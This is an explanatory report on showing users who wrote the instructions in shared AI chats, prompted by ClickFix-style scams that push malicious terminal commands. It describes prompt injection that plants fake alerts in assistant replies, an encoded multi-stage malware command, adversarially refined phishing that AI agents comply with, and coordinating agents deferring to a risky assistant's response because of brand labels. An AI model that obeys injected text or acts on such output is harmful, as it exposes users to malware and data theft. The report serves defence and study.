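The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 exclude source code and very short outputs from the marking rule, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. A terminal command would probably fall under one of these exceptions. The duty to label public-interest text doesn't cover a chatbot reply that only the user can see. It might not cover a published installation guide either, and if it did, the attacker would have to add the label.

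California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* presents the watermark as a response to both sets of rules, but the California act covers images, video and audio, not text. Providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and mark each file with hidden information about the provider, the system and the time of creation. The tool must not reveal personal information about the file's creator. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to let users see such provenance information.

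Under the EU guidelines, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, and a notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. If regulators treated a custom GPT such as "Plus 5.6" as an agent acting for its builder, users would be entitled to know who the builder was. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the firm's summary doesn't mention custom assistants or shared conversations.

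## How should an AI assistant show where an instruction came from?

AI companies know things about a shared chat that its readers can't see, such as whether the author has proved their identity. It is hard to give readers the facts they need before they act without creating another badge for attackers to copy.

### What a good design has to do

Readers need to know who wrote an instruction and who, if anyone, endorses it. An accurate notice on the guide signed "Apple Support" would have been "An unidentified user published this page. Anthropic has not checked it." The notice would not have shown that the command was harmful, but it would have removed the main reason to assume the command was safe.

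The notice should appear where people act. The bank customers in Schechter and colleagues' study didn't react to the missing padlock while they were busy with the page below it. Someone who pastes a command acts in the terminal, and may not be pasting what they saw, because a page can display one command and copy another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*).

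Page content must not be able to imitate the notice. A browser's address bar is a trusted interface area, a part of the screen that a page can't draw on. Virtual reality has no such area, because the page controls everything the user sees. *Look Before You Leap* (Hosfelt, Outlaw et al., 2021) tried three substitutes on nine people. One was a logo that always stayed in view and moved to eye level when the browser prompted the user, so a forged logo would appear as a second one. The others were a character and a symbol that the browser assigned to each user at random, so a page's author couldn't know what to copy.

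With the logo, people rated their likelihood of continuing at 4.33 out of 5 for the real version and 1.22 and 1.56 for two forgeries. The design they liked best was the least effective, and a forgery of it fooled four of them (44%). The sample was small and the researchers had just explained how each design worked, so the results don't reliably show which design works best. Still, they are a good reason to test whether people can spot forgeries of a notice, as well as asking whether they like it.

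An attacker may be able to influence any part of an assistant's reply, so the notice belongs in a strip outside the conversation that neither the model nor a user's page can change. The strip also has to stay in view, because attackers could draw a fake one inside the page, like the fake browser windows in Jackson and colleagues' study.

The notice should show the main facts without a click, because most people who had sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. It should also state only what somebody has checked, as in "Homebrew has proved that it controls this account". This is longer than a green tick for a verified author, but the tick would probably make people think the instructions were safe too.

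### Changing the page and its address

The simplest option is to remove misleading cues, such as the company's logo and product styling, from pages that strangers publish. This gives attackers nothing new to copy, and Chrome has already done something similar with the padlock. But the pages would still have the company's web address, and people may be wary of honest pages that look unfamiliar. In the shop survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, fewer people were willing to order when the padlock was missing.

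If AI companies moved users' shared pages to a separate domain, the company's own domain would again be good evidence that the company wrote a page. Employers could also block shared pages without blocking the assistant, which matters if attackers use AI companies' domains mainly to get past filters.

Anthropic already uses a separate domain for artifacts, but readers don't see it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* explains that claude.ai displays each web artifact in a frame, loaded from the artifact's own address at claudeusercontent.com. According to an explanation quoted in Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts*, this protects the user's main Claude session from malicious code. Readers still visit an address on claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts*.

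A separate domain can be misleading too. GitLab puts users' pages on gitlab.io, where the attackers in Trend Micro's study chose addresses such as claude-code-app.gitlab.io, which got 486 hits in the first wave. An AI company should therefore assign random addresses instead of letting users choose them. The domain should probably not contain the product's name either, because most people in Reynolds and colleagues' study of web addresses looked for an organisation's name. The main drawbacks are that honest pages may look suspicious without the brand in their address, and that the company would have to redirect old links.

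Naming the author beside each instruction shows where it came from, but it can expose people who share something personal. Fortune (2026) reported that seemingly private Claude chats appeared in Google's search results in July 2026, and including the authors' names would have made that worse. OpenAI makes shared ChatGPT conversations anonymous by default. According to Anthropic, signed-in colleagues see who published a public artifact made with Claude Code, while outsiders see only the notice that the content is unverified.

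An unchecked name can be worse than no name, so a reasonable compromise is for an AI company to call every author "an unidentified user" by default and display a name only after checking it.

Anthropic has also changed how people share chats. *Share a chat with specific people* describes email invitations as the default and public links as an alternative. The email includes the sharer's name, which helps if the recipient knows them. But if that name is the unchecked display name, a stranger could use the name "Apple Support" and send an invitation through Anthropic's email system. Anthropic asks search engines not to list public chats, but this doesn't stop anyone from advertising them.

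### Marking text from outside pages

An assistant could label any text from an outside page with that page's address. In Permiso's demonstration, this would have shown where the fake security alert came from. The case for labeling is strongest in a private chat, where the reader hasn't opened a stranger's page and has little reason to suspect that a stranger wrote any of the text.

The model can't reliably label the source of an instruction itself, because instructions hidden in a page may also influence the label. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved. Ordinary software could instead compare the links and commands in a reply with the pages the assistant has read, and add a label such as "This link comes from example.com". That would catch a copied link but not an instruction that the model had reworded. An assistant that reads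 many pages would also produce many labels, so it would be better to label only links, commands and phone numbers rather than every sentence.

So far, OpenAI has labeled features instead of text. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a standard "Elevated Risk" label for features such as internet access in Codex. The label can help someone decide whether to turn on a feature, but not whether to follow a particular instruction.

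The same announcement introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off live web access, images in replies and several other functions. It has been rolling out to personal accounts since June and is mainly meant to stop private data from leaking. ChatGPT can still read saved copies of web pages in this mode, so hidden instructions on a saved page could presumably still put a fake alert in a reply.

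### Warnings on pasted commands

Apple added a warning about pasted commands to macOS 26.4 in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Opera added one in July, and Google added one in October for people who use Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode. Windows Terminal already had a more basic check.

| Warning | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
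| macOS, possible malware | Someone who rarely uses Terminal pastes text from a browser, email or chat program | Terminal blocks the paste but offers a "Paste Anyway" button |
| macOS, known malware | The command or script contains known malware | macOS blocks it |
| Opera | The copied text resembles a harmful command | Opera blocks the copy unless the user holds a button for more than five seconds |
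| Chrome, Enhanced Protection | Google's servers judge a copied command to be dangerous | Chrome displays a warning |
| Windows Terminal | The pasted text contains a line break | Terminal asks for confirmation |

Apple's first alert doesn't depend on what the command does. According to the GitHub user acodega, in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, even "hello world" can trigger it. Terminal checks which program the text came from, whether the user has opened Terminal in the past 30 days, and whether the Mac has any developer tools. The alert is therefore an incidental cue to danger, but it can still be useful, because someone who never uses Terminal and suddenly pastes a command from a web page may well be following a scammer's instructions.

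The exemptions are a bigger weakness. People with common developer tools never see the alert, even though the attackers Trend Micro described mostly targeted programmers. Clicking "Paste Anyway" once also turns the alert off permanently.

Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* tells users that they can go ahead if they're certain the command comes from a trusted source. But someone reading a guide on claude.ai signed "Apple Support" might be certain of that. The alert would be more useful if it identified the source, and browsers can already attach a page's address to copied text. But displaying only "claude.ai" could mislead users again, because it wouldn't show that a user had published the page. The website would also have to give the browser that information.

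Opera (2026) turns its protection on by default and checks the text on the user's own computer. To override a block, users have to hold a button for five seconds, which is hard to do by accident. They can also view the first 120 characters of the blocked text, though this won't help much if the command is encoded. The riskiest feature is the option to always allow commands from a site, which Opera suggests for sources such as GitHub. A programmer who did this for claude.ai would also allow commands from every stranger who publishes there.

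Chrome removes personal details from suspicious commands before sending them to Google. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, calls the new protection better but more intrusive. Google says Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from scams than Chrome's standard mode. But Pogorelec explains that this figure compares how many warnings users see in the two modes, and false alarms would raise it too, so it doesn't show that people have fewer infections.

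The Windows check misses any harmful command that fits on one line. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) adds that the check works only if users suspect they might be under attack. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) suggests that employers disable the Run dialog, a Windows box for entering commands, for staff who don't need it.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Harmful pages are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless ones. This would happen if, for example, 1 in 10,000 shared pages were harmful and the detector caught 95% of the harmful pages but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

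| Invented data, one million pages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%, so there are about 105 false alarms for each true one.

The alarms may still save time overall. If each one takes 30 seconds, users spend about 53 minutes on alarms for every harmful page the detector catches. If an infection wastes 10 hours, the alarms save time as long as at least 9% of the people they warn about a harmful page would otherwise have run the command.

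That assumes people take every alarm seriously. Someone who opens 20 such pages a day would see an alarm about every five days but a correct one only about every 17 months. After dismissing about a hundred false alarms, they would probably dismiss the correct one too. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Another solution is to interrupt people only on pages that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose that 2,000 of the million pages contain a terminal command and get most of their visitors from paid ads, and that these include 80 of the 100 harmful pages. The same detector would flag 76 harmful pages and about 19 harmless ones, so 80% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 24 harmful pages instead of 5. This filter is practical because the malicious claude.ai links in Trend Micro's study contained the tags that Google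 adds to paid clicks.

The company could also review flagged pages before publishing them. At two minutes a page, reviewing all 10,094 would take about 340 hours. If each page has 50 readers, warning every reader instead would cause half a million needless interruptions and take nearly 4,200 hours of their time. The review would delay some honest authors, but readers would see far fewer false alarms.

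Blocking every flagged page without review would remove about 105 harmless pages for each harmful one. That makes sense only if a harmful page does more than 105 times as much damage as removing a harmless one. Reserving automatic blocking for known malware, as Apple does, would be better.

Chrome also now matches its warnings to the strength of the evidence. It reserves its full-page red warning for sites known to be malicious and uses a milder one for pages that only look suspicious. Pogorelec quotes a Google manager who says this lets Chrome safely display more warnings. If people learn that the red warning is nearly always right, they have a reason to obey it. But the milder warnings could become routine, and Google's count of warnings doesn't measure whether people ignore them.

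### Can software check for the user?

AI models can already recognise some of these attacks, as ChatGPT and Claude did in tests by Kaspersky and Moonlock. Anthropic could have kept Moonlock's chat offline by acting on Claude's warning.

Commands can be harder to judge than guides. In the attack that Trend Micro examined, the pasted line hid a web address in encoded text. The script at that address contained more encoded text, which checked the computer's keyboard settings, stopped if it found a Russian layout, and otherwise downloaded malware that steals data. Software could easily decode the first address and show it to the user, but it would have to follow several more steps to find the malware, and a trial run on a computer with a Russian layout would miss it.

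Attackers can also keep revising their text until it gets past a checker. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested phishing emails on six AI agents that managed an inbox. All six handled every email from older public collections safely. The researchers then used each agent's responses to improve the instructions for writing new emails. Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 to 0.95, where higher is worse, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained fairly stable.

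In a test of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the harmful requests. The detection rates may be slightly too low, since an agent that replied without disclosing anything still counted as missing the attack. The agents were also general assistants, not dedicated phishing detectors. Even so, a good score on old attacks doesn't show that a checker can withstand new ones.

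Displayed identity can also mislead AI agents, much as a logo can mislead people. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied coordinating agents, which divide a task among other agents and decide whose advice to follow. Each coordinating agent had four assistants, one of which had a risky goal. Labels showed whether each assistant belonged to the coordinating agent's own model family. The coordinating agent obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were accurate and in 74.6% when they were reversed.

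The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the paper's examples changed the group of assistants along with the label. But a broader result suggests that coordinating agents gave too little weight to evidence. They still acted on the risky response 72% of the time on average when another assistant contradicted it.

Proving that the labels were genuine didn't solve the problem. Mao and colleagues tried this with one coordinating model, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs, and its harm score rose in all three, with the largest rise from 17.6 to 24.1. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm score rose slightly in two of the three programs. Requiring a check before any action helped in two programs but made most measures worse in the third. In one of the programs where it helped, it also increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

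A checking program should probably judge a command before it sees the author's name or the web address. Otherwise, it might approve a harmful command because it appears on a claude.ai page, which is the mistake the program is supposed to prevent. A separate check, with its own result, should verify the author's identity.

### Redesigning a shared chat

The following redesign combines several of these options. A strip that stays in view at the top of the page displays "An unidentified user published this page. Anthropic has not checked it." If Anthropic has confirmed the author's identity, the first sentence gives the author's name, but the second sentence stays.

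| Part of the page | Current problem | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | It suggests that the company wrote the page | A separate domain with random addresses | Ask readers who wrote the page |
| Author's name | Users can type any name | No name until the company has checked it | Have testers try to register well-known names |
| Notice | Readers can miss or misunderstand it | A fixed strip, with a short version beside each command | Put a forged strip in the page and count how many people believe it |
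| Full-page designs | They can look like messages from the company | A border and the strip around every design | Show readers a fake outage notice and ask who posted it |
| Earlier messages | Authors can remove the requests that steered the model | A line showing where messages are missing | Ask readers whether the author influenced the answer |
| Copy button | It copies a command that few readers understand | A panel showing the decoded command and any outside address it contacts | Count how many safe and harmful commands people run |
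| Report link | A reader may not notice it | A second link beside each command | Measure how quickly testers report a planted page |

The border matters most for pages like the fake outage notice that Maharaj described. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* says readers can already report a shared chat from the top of the page without signing in, so the second link is a small addition. The FAQ also tells readers to check that a link comes from a trusted source, but this is little help to someone who found the link through an ad.

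The panel beside the command is likely to be the most useful change because it describes the instruction itself. For example, it might read "This command downloads a program from an outside website and runs it immediately." Many legitimate installers do the same, so the panel shouldn't label the command dangerous. It also shouldn't label any command safe, since the software can't check everything a download will do.

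The best test for changes that might affect whether people run a command is the virtual-computer experiment described earlier, with both safe and harmful commands. A change works if people run fewer harmful commands than they would without it, and nearly as many safe ones.

Researchers could test these changes together by randomly turning each one on or off for every participant. To detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of people running a harmful command, they would need about 580 people, half with a given change and half without it. They could use the same 580 people to test all the changes, as long as one change doesn't alter the effect of another. A similar number of people would have to see safe commands.

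### How much should users have to judge?

Companies have good reasons to do most of this work. Trend Micro calls users' vigilance the last and often the least reliable barrier to an attack on claude.ai. A reader sees only one page, whereas the company can see whether a new account has published many similar ones. Trend Micro found at least 61 malicious chats in the last wave alone. A company that spots the pattern can remove them all at once, without relying on users to detect each one separately.

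The opposing view is that people should control what happens on their own computers. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with the risks of connecting ChatGPT to the web and should be free to do so. Automatic blocking can stop people from using legitimate software, and checks like Chrome's require them to share data with a company. Opera warns that no system catches every attack, so users will sometimes have to protect themselves.

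Neither view justifies leaving users to work out who wrote a page or whether a command contains known malware. The company that hosts the page is much better placed to identify the author, and security software is much better at detecting the malware. But software often can't tell whether the user wants what the command does. A command to erase a disk may be right for someone who is selling a computer and disastrous for someone who only wants to free up space. The user has to make that decision, but the software can at least explain, before the command runs, that it will erase the disk.
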